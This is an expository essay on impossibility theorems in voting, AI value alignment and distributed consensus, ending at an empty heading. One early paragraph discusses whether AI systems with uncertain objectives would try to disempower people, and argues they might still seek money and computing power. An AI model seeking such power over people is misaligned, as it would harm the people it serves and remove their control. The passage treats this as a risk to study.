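In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley thought Arrow's theorem might not apply to AI systems, because the theorem treats different people's preferences as incomparable. He was more concerned about theorems in population ethics, which asks how to compare populations of different sizes and levels of happiness. Gustaf Arrhenius proved in 2000 that every complete ranking of populations has at least one of six unwelcome implications. One is that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better. In his proof, the principles that rule out all six implications together require each population in a series to be better than the next, and the last to be better than the first.

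Eckersley proposed giving AI systems uncertain objectives. A system could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, as Sen did with options. It would have to leave at least two pairs in a cycle of outcomes unranked, because if it ranked all but one, transitivity would determine the last.

A system could also assign probabilities to different rankings. Suppose that three principles require A to be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Every ranking violates at least one of them, so the three probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one is 1/3 or more. For a cycle of *n* + 1 steps, Eckersley's lower bound on the largest probability of violation is 1/(*n* + 1). Picking one of Condorcet's three voters at random and adopting her ranking meets this bound, since it violates each of the three majority preferences with probability 1/3.

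The system still has to act, and Eckersley suggested that it could ask for human supervision or choose at random among actions that are likely enough to be best. It would then sometimes violate each principle, but wouldn't systematically sacrifice one to the others. He also conjectured that powerful systems with uncertain objectives would not try to disempower people unless those people threatened a wide range of objectives. That is doubtful, because money and computing power may help a system reach almost any outcome, even if it doesn't know which is best.

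## Quantitative voting theorems: why allowing a few failures does not help

Arrow's theorem guarantees only that every rule fails on at least one profile of voters' rankings. Three options have six rankings without ties, so *n* voters can produce 6^*n* profiles, and the theorem leaves open the possibility that a good rule fails on just one of them. With 100 voters, that would be one profile in about 10^78, which would be an acceptable risk. Tolerating rare failures works in a similar way for the halting problem on a common kind of Turing machine.

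Allowing a few failures does not avoid Arrow's impossibility result. A quantitative impossibility theorem gives a lower bound on how often, or by how much, any procedure must violate the requirements. Several such theorems about voting assume that each voter independently picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. Under that assumption, a rule for three options that satisfies IIA and almost always returns a consistent ranking must be nearly a dictatorship, unless it puts one option first or last almost regardless of the votes.

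### Kalai's formula

Kalai (2002), in *A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and Arrow's theorem*, gave a formula for the chance that a rule returns a consistent outcome on three options. We can write voter *i*'s ranking as three signs. The sign *x*ᵢ is +1 if she prefers A to B and −1 if she prefers B to A. Likewise, *y*ᵢ records whether she prefers B to C, and *z*ᵢ whether she prefers C to A. If all three signs matched, her preferences would form a cycle. The other six combinations are the six possible rankings.

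The rule is a function *f* that takes one sign from each voter and returns a sign for society. Society compares A with B by *f*(*x*), where *x* lists the voters' signs for that pair, and compares the other two pairs by *f*(*y*) and *f*(*z*). IIA holds because each comparison depends only on the votes for that pair. To treat the options symmetrically, the rule uses the same *f* for every pair, and reversing every vote reverses the result. The outcome is consistent unless *f*(*x*), *f*(*y*) and *f*(*z*) are all equal.

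O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, give a short proof of the formula.

1. For any three signs *p*, *q* and *r*, the expression 3/4 − (*pq* + *qr* + *rp*)/4 is 0 if all three are equal and 1 if they are not. The chance of a consistent outcome is therefore the average value of this expression when *p*, *q* and *r* are society's three signs.
2. By symmetry, the three products have the same average, so the chance is 3/4 minus 3/4 of the average of *f*(*x*)*f*(*y*).
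3. A voter's signs *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ agree for two of the six rankings (A, B, C and C, B, A) and differ for the other four. The average of *x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ is therefore (2 − 4)/6, or −1/3.

The average of *f*(*x*)*f*(*y*) is the noise stability of *f* at correlation −1/3, written Stab(*f*) here. In general, noise stability measures how closely the results of *f* match on two random lists of votes, when each voter's two signs have a given correlation. If the correlation is close to 1, the second list is like a slightly miscounted copy of the first. At −1/3, each voter's second sign is the opposite of her first with probability 2/3. Kalai's formula is

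chance of a consistent outcome = 3/4 − (3/4) Stab(*f*).

If society's three signs were independent coin flips, Stab(*f*) would be 0 and the chance would be 3/4. If voter 1 is a dictator, *f*(*x*) is *x*₁, so Stab(*f*) is −1/3 and the chance is 1.

### Why a nearly perfect rule is nearly a dictatorship

We can write any rule *f* as a sum of products of votes. Majority voting with three voters, for example, is

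½*x*₁ + ½*x*₂ + ½*x*₃ − ½*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃.

The squares of the coefficients always add up to 1. Let W₁ be the part of this total that comes from single votes, W₂ the part from products of two votes, and so on. For majority voting with three voters, W₁ is 3/4 and W₃ is 1/4. A product of *k* votes in the first list has correlation (−1/3)^*k* with the same product in the second, and different products have correlation zero. So for this rule

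Stab(*f*) = −(1/3)(3/4) − (1/27)(1/4) = −7/27,

and the chance of a consistent outcome is 17/18. A direct count confirms this, since 12 of the 216 profiles are versions of Condorcet's cycle.

If reversing every vote reverses the result, only products of an odd number of votes occur, and the formula becomes

chance = 3/4 + W₁/4 + W₃/36 + W₅/324 + …

Single votes contribute at least nine times as much per unit of weight as anything else, so the chance that the rule does not fail is at most 7/9 + (2/9)W₁, where W₁ is the weight on single votes. If the rule fails on a share *ε* of profiles, W₁ must be at least 1 − 9*ε*/2.

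Suppose first that W₁ is exactly 1. Then *f* is a weighted sum of single votes, *c*₁*x*₁ + … + *c*ₙ*x*ₙ, and reversing voter *i*'s vote changes the sum by 2|*c*ᵢ|. But *f* takes only the values +1 and −1, so it can change only by 0 or 2, and every *c*ᵢ must be 0, 1 or −1. Since the squares of the coefficients add up to 1, exactly one coefficient isn't zero, so the rule either copies one voter's vote or reverses it.

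Ehud Friedgut, Kalai and Assaf Naor extended this to values near 1. If W₁ is at least 1 − *ε*, then *f* agrees with a rule that always copies or always reverses one voter's vote, except on at most a fraction *Cε* of vote lists, where the constant *C* doesn't depend on the number of voters.

Some non-dictatorial rules do meet Arrow's conditions on almost every profile. Suppose 11 voters rank three alternatives, and society follows voter 1 on every pair unless the other ten all disagree with her. This rule satisfies IIA and weak Pareto, and voter 1 is not quite a dictator. If the voters' rankings are random, the other ten all oppose her on a given pair with probability 1/1,024. Society therefore departs from her ranking on fewer than 0.3% of profiles, and cycles can occur only on those profiles. The rule comes this close to meeting Arrow's conditions because voter 1 almost always gets her way.

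A pairwise rule that gives every voter equal power can't bring failures much below 8% in a large random electorate. Under such a rule, the coefficients of the single votes are all equal. Their sum is the average of *f*(*x*)(*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ), which can't exceed the average absolute value of *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ, or about √(2*n*/π). This limits W₁ to about 2/π, and the chance of a consistent outcome to about 0.919.

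Majority voting comes close to that limit. As the number of voters grows, its noise stability approaches 1 − (2/π) arccos(−1/3), or about −0.216, and its chance of a consistent outcome approaches 0.912. Georges-Théodule Guilbaud calculated this chance in 1952, but only for majority voting, as *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem* (2020) points out. Mossel (2021) explains in *Probabilistic View of Voting, Paradoxes, and Manipulation* that, in the limit, no rule that favours neither option in a pair and gives no single voter much influence produces noticeably fewer cycles than majority voting, even though Condorcet had used his cycle as an objection to it.

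### Other rules and weaker conditions

Kalai's theorem requires each pairwise comparison to be equally likely to go either way. *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (Mossel, 2009) removed this requirement and allowed any number *k* of options. For every *ε* there is a *δ*, independent of the number of voters, such that any rule that satisfies IIA and returns an inconsistent outcome on less than a share *δ* of profiles agrees with some always-consistent rule on all but a share *k*²*ε* of them. Mossel's *δ* was exp(−*C*/*ε*²¹), where *C* is a constant.

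That *δ* is extremely small. *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Keller, 2010) replaced it with a power of *ε*. If a rule fails on at most a share *C*(*ε*/*k*²)³ of profiles, it agrees with an always-consistent rule on all but a share *ε* of them. The exponent 3 is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

An example similar to Keller's shows why. Society always ranks A above B. It ranks C above A only if a very large majority of voters does, and the same goes for ranking B above C. Random votes produce each of these majorities with probability *ε*. The only possible cycle needs both at once, but a voter who supports both must rank the options B, C, A, so each majority makes the other less likely, and the cycle's probability is only about *ε*³. If society always ranked A above C, the rule would always be consistent, and only a share *ε* of outcomes would change.

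Keller's constant *C* is still extremely small, because his proof uses Mossel's theorem for rules far from any always-consistent one. For rules in general, Keller's theorem shows that the probability of failure can't shrink to zero as electorates grow, but it gives no useful figure for an actual election. The 8% figure for rules that treat voters equally is usable.

The always-consistent rules in these theorems include some that are not dictatorships, because neither theorem assumes weak Pareto. In 1972 Robert Wilson dropped that condition from Arrow's theorem and found that unless some comparison is fixed in advance, society copies one voter, reverses one voter, or is indifferent between all the options. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem Without Unanimity* (2009) covers rankings without ties, where the options fall into blocks whose order never changes. Society copies or reverses a single voter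 within any block of three or more options, so the order can depend on more than one voter only within a block of exactly two.

For example, society might always rank A and B above C and D, and use majority voting within each pair. This rule has no dictator, satisfies IIA and never produces a cycle. But it ranks A above C even when every voter prefers C. Dropping weak Pareto therefore gives a designer almost nothing useful.

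Noam Nisan suggested a different way to allow a few failures, which is to insist on a consistent ranking and let IIA fail occasionally. We draw a random profile, keep every voter's preference between two options, and redraw the rest. The rule nearly satisfies IIA if society's ranking of those two options rarely changes. Mossel gives Nisan's argument that such a rule is no better:

1. Take a rule *F* that nearly satisfies IIA. Define a new rule *G* that ranks *x* above *y* whenever *F* does so in most of the profiles with the same individual preferences between *x* and *y*.
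2. *G* satisfies IIA exactly, and it rarely differs from *F*.
3. *F* always returns a consistent ranking, so *G* nearly always does.
4. By the quantitative Arrow theorem, *G* is close to an always-consistent rule that satisfies IIA, and therefore so is *F*.

The Borda count is far from any such rule, so with random voters its violations of IIA can't become rare, even in a very large electorate.

Weakening transitivity fails too. If social indifference need not be transitive, then by Gibbard's theorem society has oligarchs, each of whom can block a strict social preference. An even weaker requirement is that strict social preferences never form a cycle, which guarantees that every finite set of options contains one that no other beats. In 1972 Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein proved that, under this requirement and with four or more voters, some voter has a veto, meaning that society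 never strictly prefers *y* to *x* if that voter strictly prefers *x* to *y*.

Their theorem keeps Arrow's conditions of unrestricted domain, IIA and weak Pareto, and adds positive responsiveness, which means that any tie breaks in favour of *x* as soon as one voter moves towards *x*. Without positive responsiveness, there are rules that give nobody a veto. For example, with three options, society could strictly prefer *x* to *y* only when more than two thirds of the voters do. A cycle would need three such majorities, which takes more than 2*n* votes in total, but each of the *n* voters can support at most two of the three steps, so no cycle can occur.

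Under a two-thirds rule, nearly every pair of options ties in a large random electorate, because neither option is likely to reach two thirds against the other. With *m* options, the same argument requires a majority of more than (*m* − 1)/*m*. Once there are as many options as voters, only a unanimous vote is enough, so every voter has a veto again.

### How often voters can manipulate

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees at least one profile in which some voter gains by submitting a false ranking, but it doesn't show how common such profiles are. In 2008 Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan proved that they are not extremely rare when there are three options and the voting rule treats the options alike. If the rule is far from a dictatorship, a random false ranking by a random voter succeeds with a probability that shrinks no faster than an inverse power of the number of voters. *A Quantitative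 Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011), which they wrote with Nathan Keller, derives the result from the quantitative Arrow theorems.

Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended this to *q* options, for any *q* of at least four. They proved that at least a share

*ε*² / (10⁴ *n*³ *q*³⁰)

of profiles allow manipulation, where *ε* is the rule's distance from the nearest dictatorship. Mossel and Miklós Rácz then covered rules that don't treat the options alike, in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011). Their bound for *k* options is

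*ε*¹⁵ / (10³⁹ *n*⁶⁷ *k*¹⁶⁶),

where *ε* is the distance from the nearest rule that voters can't manipulate.

These bounds matter because they shrink only polynomially in *n*, whereas a single profile's share of the total, one in 6^*n*, shrinks exponentially. They are useless as estimates for real elections. With three options and *ε* = 1/10, the second bound exceeds one in 6^*n* only from about 400 voters, when both are below one in 10^300.

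For plurality voting, in which the option with the most first places wins, the true frequency is much higher, though it falls as the electorate grows. One voter can change the winner only if the top two options are within one vote of each other. Mossel notes that the chance of this in a random profile is of order 1/√*n*, or roughly one in a thousand for a million voters. Allowing a few failures therefore helps much more with manipulation by one voter than with cycles.

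Allowing a few failures does not help against organised groups. With *n* voters, the gap between the top two options is typically of order √*n* votes, so a group much larger than √*n* will very probably contain enough voters who can gain by switching. In an electorate of a million, a group of many thousands is enough, though it is a small share of the total.

### Computational hardness as protection

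Even when a useful false ranking exists, a voter has to find it. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, proposed using the difficulty of finding one as a defence against manipulation. They presented a voting rule whose winner is easy to compute, but for which finding a successful manipulation is NP-complete, even for a voter who knows all the other ballots.

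They also found that many standard rules have no such protection. According to *Complexity of Voting* (Endriss, 2009), plurality voting and the Borda count are easy to manipulate, but manipulating the single transferable vote is NP-complete. The single transferable vote repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers each of its ballots to the next choice on that ballot.

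NP-completeness has the same logical form as the impossibility theorems. Unless NP-complete problems can all be solved quickly, every fast algorithm fails on some elections, but those elections may be few and unusual. A would-be manipulator can accept a few failures even if a designer can't.

Computational hardness does not prevent manipulation when there are few options. A voter who ranks four options has only 24 possible ballots, so she can compute the winner for each and submit the ballot whose winner she likes best. The hardness results concern elections in which the number of options grows without limit.

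Ranking more options protects less against manipulation than the number of possible ballots suggests. Mossel and Rácz's bound holds even for voters who only reorder four neighbouring options in their true ranking. With ten options there are 3,628,800 possible ballots, but at most 161 differ from the true one in this way. If the rule's winner is easy to compute, a voter who knows the other ballots can quickly check all 161. The theorem guarantees that this search succeeds for at least one voter on a share of profiles that shrinks at most polynomially in *n* and *k*.

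Isaksson and colleagues concluded that computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely". That wording is suitably modest, since the guaranteed share is tiny and no theorem of this kind proves that most manipulable elections are easy to manipulate. But hardness protects an election only if there are many options, one voter can change the winner, and no small reordering of her ballot would do it. In most large plurality elections, for example, a single voter can't manipulate the result because the race isn't close. When it is close, finding the manipulation is easy.

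### Why domain restrictions survive

The quantitative theorems measure how often a voting rule fails on random profiles, which are almost never single-peaked. With three options, four of the six rankings are single-peaked on any given line. There are three possible lines, so *n* random voters all fit one of them with probability at most 3 × (2/3)^*n*. For 100 voters this is less than one in 10^17. Majority voting can therefore fail on almost 9% of all profiles without failing on any single-peaked profile with an odd number of voters.

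Mossel also covered voters who favour some rankings over others, as long as each ranking is as likely as its reverse. The guarantee weakens quickly as the rarest ranking becomes rarer. If that ranking has probability *α*, the exponent in his formula for *δ* is 3 + 1/(2*α*²), which is 21 for fully random voters (*α* = 1/6) but 5,003 when *α* is 1%. On a single-peaked domain some rankings never occur, so *α* is 0 and the theorem doesn't apply.

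A later version, by Mossel, Krzysztof Oleszkiewicz and Arnab Sen, requires only that voters choose independently from the same distribution and that every ranking has some chance of occurring. Cycles can be extremely rare under these assumptions. Suppose that each of 1,001 voters ranks the options A, B, C with probability 1/2, and in each of the other five ways with probability 1/10. On average, 70% of voters prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer A to C. A cycle requires at least one of these majorities to reverse, which happens with probability below one in 10^30. The theorem still holds, because majority voting with these voters is nearly the same as a rule that always returns A, B, C.

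Real electorates are more like this one than like voters who rank candidates at random. Barbaro and Kurella's election surveys contained five majority cycles, whereas random rankings would have produced more than 700. Mossel remarks that paradoxes seem more likely when voters have no bias towards a particular candidate, and his calculation of the 8.8% limit assumes no such bias. So a designer can expect very few cycles from majority voting if the electorate leans clearly one way on each pair of candidates, but no pairwise rule that gives voters equal power can keep cycles rare when the electorate is evenly divided.

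## Consensus without timing guarantees: the FLP proof and randomization

Although allowing rare failures does little for voting rules that must meet Arrow's conditions, it greatly helps computers that must agree over an asynchronous network. The FLP theorem covers only deterministic protocols, and processes that flip coins can reach agreement with probability 1. They never disagree, and the only possible failure is a run that never finishes.

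### The consensus problem

In the consensus problem, each process starts with an input of 0 or 1 and may later decide on a value, which it can't change afterwards. Aspnes, in *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus*, lists the three conditions that researchers now usually require:

- Agreement: all processes that decide choose the same value.
- Validity: that value is the input of some process.
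- Termination: every process that doesn't crash eventually decides.

Any protocol that met these conditions would also meet the weaker ones that Fischer and colleagues used, so their theorem rules it out too.

In distributed computing, a safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Agreement and validity are safety properties, in a sense unrelated to AI safety, and termination is a liveness property. A run that violates a safety property does so at some definite step, but no finite part of a run can show that a decision will never come.

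Until a late message arrives, a process has received the same messages whether the sender has crashed or is only slow, so it can't distinguish the two cases. A deterministic process must therefore do the same thing in both. Lynch (1989), in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, counted over 100 impossibility results in the field and found that all the proofs rest on such limits of local knowledge.

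### The FLP proof

A configuration describes the whole system at one moment. It consists of the internal state of every process and all the messages not yet delivered. In one step, a single process receives a waiting message, or nothing, and then computes and sends messages of its own. Because the processes are deterministic, the choice of process and message determines the next configuration.

A configuration is open (Fischer and colleagues call it bivalent) if some runs from it lead to a decision of 0 and others to a decision of 1. Otherwise it is committed to 0 or to 1. The proof assumes that some protocol never produces disagreement and always reaches a decision when at most one process crashes, then derives a contradiction in three stages.

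First, some initial configuration is open. With three processes, we can get from the inputs 000 to 111 by changing one input at a time, through 001 and 011. By validity, 000 is committed to 0 and 111 to 1. If none of the four were open, two neighbours would be committed to different values, say 001 to 0 and 011 to 1. These differ only in the second process's input. If that process crashes before it sends anything, the other two have no information about its input, so they reach the same decision from both configurations. This contradicts the assumption that the configurations are committed to different values.

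Second, if a configuration is open and a message *m* is waiting for process *p*, the network can always deliver *m*, perhaps after some other steps, and leave the outcome open. Suppose this were false. Then delivering *m* would always commit the system, to 0 at some moments and to 1 at others, since both decisions are still possible. There would then be two configurations X and Y, one step apart, such that delivering *m* in X commits the system to 0 and delivering it in Y commits it to 1. (The opposite case works the same way.) Let *q* be the process that takes the step from X to Y.

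- If *q* and *p* are different processes, the order of their two steps makes no difference to the result. Starting from X, the system ends in the same configuration whether *p* receives *m* before *q*'s step or after it. But that configuration is committed to 0 in the first order and to 1 in the second.
- If *q* is *p* itself, let *p* pause in X. The others can't wait for it forever, because it may have crashed, so they eventually reach a decision without it. Then *p* wakes up. If it receives *m* at once, the system ends up exactly as if *p* had received *m* before the others moved, so their decision must be 0. If *p* first takes the step to Y and then receives *m*, their decision must be 1 for the same reason. But they decided before *p* did either of these things.

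Third, the network can repeat this forever. It keeps the processes in a queue, delivers the oldest waiting message to the process at the front, and then moves that process to the back. By the second stage, the network can always deliver that message and leave the outcome open, though it may have to schedule some other steps first. Every process keeps taking steps, and every message arrives, but no process ever decides.

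No process crashes in this run. The processes fail to decide because they must be able to continue if any one of them stops, and the network delays one at the wrong moment. Fischer and colleagues concluded that every asynchronous protocol for committing database transactions has a "window of vulnerability", a period in which a delay to one process can make all the others wait indefinitely.

The proof does not rule out protocols that never disagree but may fail to finish. Their usefulness depends on how likely they are to run forever, and an adversary who controls the network can make a deterministic protocol do so.

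### Ben-Or's protocol

Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, let the processes flip coins. His protocol works for *n* processes, of which up to *t* may crash, provided that *n* is greater than 2*t*. Every protocol needs that condition, even if it uses coins. If half of the processes might crash, each half would have to be able to decide without receiving messages from the other. If one half had input 0, the other had input 1, and the network delayed all messages between them, the two halves would decide differently.

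Each process keeps a preference, initially its input. It then goes through numbered rounds and labels each message with the round number, so that recipients can tell messages from different rounds apart.

1. Send the preference to all processes, including itself, as a vote. Wait for *n* − *t* votes.
2. If more than *n*/2 votes are for the same value *v*, send "ratify *v*" to everybody. Otherwise send "?". Wait for *n* − *t* of these second messages.
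3. If at least one of them is "ratify *v*", adopt *v* as the new preference. If more than *t* of them are, also decide *v*. If all of them are "?", flip a coin for the new preference. Then start the next round.

A process never waits for more than *n* − *t* messages because the other *t* processes may have crashed.

In one example, three processes have inputs 0, 1 and 1, and one of them may crash, so each waits for only two votes. If processes 2 and 3 each receive the two votes for 1, they both send "ratify 1". If process 1 receives its own vote and one for 1, it sends "?". Suppose process 2 then receives both ratifications and decides 1. Processes 1 and 3 each wait for two messages, and only one process sent "?", so each receives at least one ratification and adopts 1. All three then vote for 1 in the next round. If the network instead delivers one 0 and one 1 to every process, they all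 send "?" and flip coins, and the three coins match with probability 1/4.

Agreement holds in every run, regardless of the coin flips. Two processes can't ratify different values in the same round, because any two majorities share a process and that process sent everybody the same vote. If a process decides *v*, it has received more than *t* ratifications. Every other process misses at most *t* of the second messages in that round, so it receives at least one ratification and adopts *v*. In the next round all votes are for *v*, and every process that completes the round decides *v*. Validity follows by the same reasoning. If all inputs are equal, everybody decides that value in the first round.

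Termination is harder to prove. Researchers imagine an adversary that chooses which process takes the next step and which message it receives. Ben-Or's adversary knows everything that has happened so far, including all past coin flips, but can't predict future ones. It can let a fast process flip its coin in some round while slower ones are still voting, then use the result to influence which value the slower ones ratify. Aguilera and Toueg (2012) gave what they believe is the first full proof that the protocol terminates against this adversary in *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm*, nearly 30 years after Ben-Or published the protocol.

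They considered two consecutive rounds and showed that, whatever the adversary does, some series of coin flips produces agreement. A value is backed in a round once more than half of the processes have entered that round preferring it. Only a backed value can receive a ratification, and at most one value can be backed per round. They then considered the moment when a process is first ready to flip a coin in the first of the two rounds.

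- If some value is already backed, it is the only one that a process can adopt from a ratification. If all the flips in this round match it, everybody leaves the round with that value.
- If no value is backed, let all flips be 0 until a process first becomes ready to flip in the second round. By then a majority has entered the second round. If 0 is backed there, let the remaining flips be 0 too, and everybody leaves the second round with 0.
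- If 0 is not backed there, some process entered the second round with 1. It can't have got 1 from a coin, so some process ratified 1 in the first round. Let the remaining flips be 1. Every process that enters the second round from now on prefers 1, so 0 can never become backed there, and everybody leaves with 1.

Two rounds involve at most 2*n* flips, so the right series comes up with probability at least 1/4^*n*. The adversary has to avoid that series in every pair of rounds forever, which has probability zero.

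### Separate coins and a shared coin

This argument gives an expected number of rounds of at most about 4^*n*. An exponential number can really occur, because the adversary can cancel out an uneven split of the coins by delaying votes. Suppose that all *n* processes have just flipped coins, and *V* of them got 1. Each process waits for only *n* − *t* votes, so the adversary can withhold up to *t* votes for 1 from it. If *V* is at least *n*/2 but no more than *n*/2 + *t*, the adversary can keep every process from receiving more than *n*/2 votes for either value. They all send "?" and flip again. The same works if more coins show 0. The processes escape only when one value gets more than *n*/2 + *t* of the flips, and a standard bound on coin flips puts the chance of that at no more than

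2e^(−2*t*²/*n*).

If *t* is a fixed share of *n*, this shrinks exponentially as *n* grows, and the expected number of rounds grows exponentially. If *t* is only of the order of √*n*, ordinary variation in the coins is often enough to defeat the adversary. Ben-Or proved that the expected number of rounds is then constant when the processes run in step. With 100 processes, an adversary that uses this strategy achieves the following:

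| Processes that may crash | Matching flips needed | Chance per round | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56 | 27% | 4 |
| 25 | 76 | 1 in 5.5 million | 5.5 million |
| 49 | 100 | 1 in 6 × 10²⁹ | 6 × 10²⁹ |

The delay comes from waiting for many separate coins to match. Rabin's *Byzantine Generals* (1983) lets all processes use the same coin. The protocol handles Byzantine faults, in which processes may send false messages as well as stop. On an asynchronous network, it tolerates fewer than *n*/10 faulty processes. Before the protocol starts, a trusted dealer prepares a list of random bits and splits each into pieces using a method by Adi Shamir. Any *t* + 1 pieces are enough to recover the bit, but fewer reveal nothing about it, so up to *t* faulty processes can't learn it on their own.

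In each round, a process requests the others' current values, waits for *n* − *t* replies, and counts how often the most common value occurs. It releases its piece of the next random bit only after this count. The bit sets a threshold of either *n*/2 or *n* − 2*t*. If the count reaches the threshold, the process adopts the most common value. Otherwise, it switches to a default. A fixed threshold wouldn't work, because the faulty processes could push some counts just above it and leave others just below.

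They can't do this for both thresholds at once. When the first non-faulty process finishes counting, it has heard from at least *n* − 2*t* non-faulty processes. If at least *n* − 4*t* of these hold the same value, every non-faulty process will count that value at least *n* − 5*t* times, which is more than *n*/2, so the lower threshold makes them all keep it. If no value has that much support, no count can reach *n* − 2*t*, so the higher threshold makes them all switch to the default. One of the two bits therefore produces agreement, and which one is fixed before anyone can know the bit. Each round succeeds with probability at least 1/2, however many processes there are. The expected total is four rounds, two to reach agreement and two more until the processes have proof of it.

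The timing of the coin's release matters as much as the coin. Aguilera and Toueg replaced the separate coins in Ben-Or's protocol with a perfect shared coin and found that, if *t* is at least *n*/3, an adversary that sees everything can then prevent a decision forever with probability 1/2. With three processes, it works like this:

1. Two processes enter a round with opposite preferences, while the adversary holds the third in the previous round, where it can still make that process leave with either value.
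2. The first two exchange votes and both send "?". One of them flips the coin, which reveals the result, say 0.
3. The adversary makes the third process enter the round with 1. There is now a majority for 1, and the third process ratifies it.
4. The process that flipped enters the next round with 0, and the third enters it with 1. The adversary holds the remaining process back. It can still make that process adopt 1, by delivering the ratification, or 0, by delivering only "?" messages and letting it use the coin.

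The adversary is again in the position it started from, and depends on chance only in the first round. Separate coins prevent this because the process that the adversary holds back would flip its own coin, whose result nobody knows yet. The shared coin can safely replace them when *t* is less than *n*/3, or when the adversary can't see the states of processes and the contents of messages.

### What the coins change

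Aspnes explains why some runs must still never reach a decision. If a randomized protocol terminated in every run, replacing each coin flip with a fixed value would give a deterministic protocol that always terminates, which the FLP theorem rules out. In the three-process example, the coins could fail to match in every round, but the probability of this happening for *k* rounds in a row is (3/4)^*k*, which is about 0.3% for 20 rounds and tends to zero as *k* grows. Randomized consensus replaces the requirement that every run terminates with the requirement that the protocol terminates with probability 1 against every adversary.

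Agreement can't be weakened in the same way. Two processes that disagree do so after finitely many flips, and any finite series of flips has a positive probability. A protocol that disagrees with probability zero therefore never disagrees. Designers can instead accept a small positive probability of disagreement, as in Rabin's version, which stops after a fixed number *R* of rounds and fails with probability at most 2^(−*R*).

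Termination with probability 1 also doesn't guarantee that a protocol will finish by any fixed deadline. Lewko (2011), in *The Contest Between Simplicity and Efficiency in Asynchronous Byzantine Agreement*, cites a result of Hagit Attiya and Keren Censor that the probability that a protocol is still running after *k*(*n* − *t*) steps is at least 1/*c*^*k*, for some constant *c*. Even a good protocol can therefore only make long runs very unlikely.

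All this depends on coins that the adversary can't predict. Under Lewko's definition, the adversary knows only the probabilities of the possible results before a process flips. If processes took their "random" bits from a formula and the adversary knew its starting value, they would be deterministic to the adversary, which could then use the FLP proof to construct an endless run. Unpredictability is therefore a further assumption about the environment, although it concerns what an attacker knows rather than how fast the network is.

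The number of steps a protocol needs depends on what else the adversary can see. In one well-studied setting, processes communicate through shared memory and all but one of them may crash. Against an adversary that sees everything, the first protocol took about 2^(*n*²) steps on average, according to Aspnes's *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020). Later protocols reduced this to the order of *n*⁴ and then *n*², which Attiya and Censor proved optimal. Aspnes also reports that each process needs only about log *n* steps if the adversary can't see the processes' internal states or values written but not yet read.

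Networks with Byzantine faults have a similar gap. Lewko proved that exponential time is unavoidable for a broad class of protocols like Ben-Or's if the adversary sees every message and controls a fixed share of the processes. In these protocols, a process ignores who sent each message and picks its next message at random from a limited number of options. A much more complicated protocol by Kapron and colleagues takes time that grows only as a power of log *n*, but it has a small chance of failure and assumes that the adversary chooses the faulty processes in advance. Some protocols take constant expected time and tolerate any number of faults below *n*/3 if the adversary lacks the computing power to break the processes' cryptography.

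Aspnes thinks the all-seeing adversary is probably too pessimistic for practical purposes, since ordinary network delays don't depend maliciously on the contents of messages. This is a good reason to assume a less powerful adversary when delays are accidental, but a weaker reason when somebody may profit from an attack, as on a blockchain.

### Current protocols

Several recent blockchain protocols use shared coins to help servers agree on the order of transactions even if some servers are malicious. Each server regularly publishes a block that refers to earlier blocks it has received. *MANTA* (2026) describes the usual method, in which servers group their rounds into waves and flip a shared coin at the end of each wave. The coin picks one block from the wave's first round as the leader. If enough later blocks already refer back to the leader, the servers commit to it and to everything it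 refers to. Otherwise, they try again in a later wave.

An attacker who knew the leader in advance could delay that block. Here the coin picks the leader only after the blocks have spread, so the attacker would have to guess which block to delay. *Pangolin* (2026) notes that an early protocol of this kind, DAG-Rider, used a shared coin to choose its leaders afterwards in order to get around the FLP theorem.

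Rabin's trusted dealer is no longer necessary. *BlueBottle* (2025) describes an asynchronous protocol whose coin can come from a threshold signature, a digital signature that the servers can produce only by combining their shares. The servers set up the keys among themselves. *Pangolin* generates its coin inside protected hardware on each server, and the hardware can check whether a block is ready to commit without revealing the leader. In the paper's own tests, Pangolin took an average of 284 milliseconds to decide on a block, less than Mysticeti, a fast protocol that relies on timing assumptions. This speed depends on trusting the hardware, because an attacker who could read the coin early would know which block to delay.

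## Partial synchrony: agreement always, progress when the network behaves

Most replicated databases reach agreement without randomization. Their designers instead assume that the network delivers messages on time some of the time, though nobody knows when. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) made this assumption precise and proved that it allows a deterministic protocol to reach consensus. The FLP theorem rules this out on a fully asynchronous network.

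### Two versions of the assumption

In a synchronous network, every message arrives within a known time Δ. Dwork and colleagues weakened this in two ways:

- Unknown bound: every run has some limit Δ on message delays, but the designer of the protocol doesn't know what it is.
- Late stabilization: the designer knows Δ, but it holds only from some unknown moment on, the global stabilization time. Before that, messages may arrive late or not at all.

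Dwork and colleagues compare the models by imagining a game between the designer and an adversary. In a synchronous network, the adversary names Δ and the designer then writes a protocol for it. With an unknown bound, the designer writes the protocol before the adversary names Δ. With late stabilization, the adversary names Δ, the designer writes the protocol, and the adversary then picks the stabilization time. The adversary wins in a fully asynchronous network, where it never has to commit to any limit.

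If a designer who doesn't know Δ guesses too low a value and treats any slower process as crashed, every process may soon count as faulty, and the agreement condition doesn't cover the decisions of faulty processes. Dwork and colleagues instead make each round longer than the last. With *n* processes, round *r* lasts *n* + *r* steps, *n* for sending messages and *r* for receiving them. From round Δ on, every message arrives in the round it was sent, although no process ever detects that this point has come.

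No real network becomes well behaved and stays that way forever, but the protocol only needs a good period long enough for the processes to decide. When the only faults are crashes, every working process among *n* decides within 4(*n* + 1) rounds after the network stabilizes, so a good period of 24 rounds is enough for five processes.

### How many faults a protocol can survive

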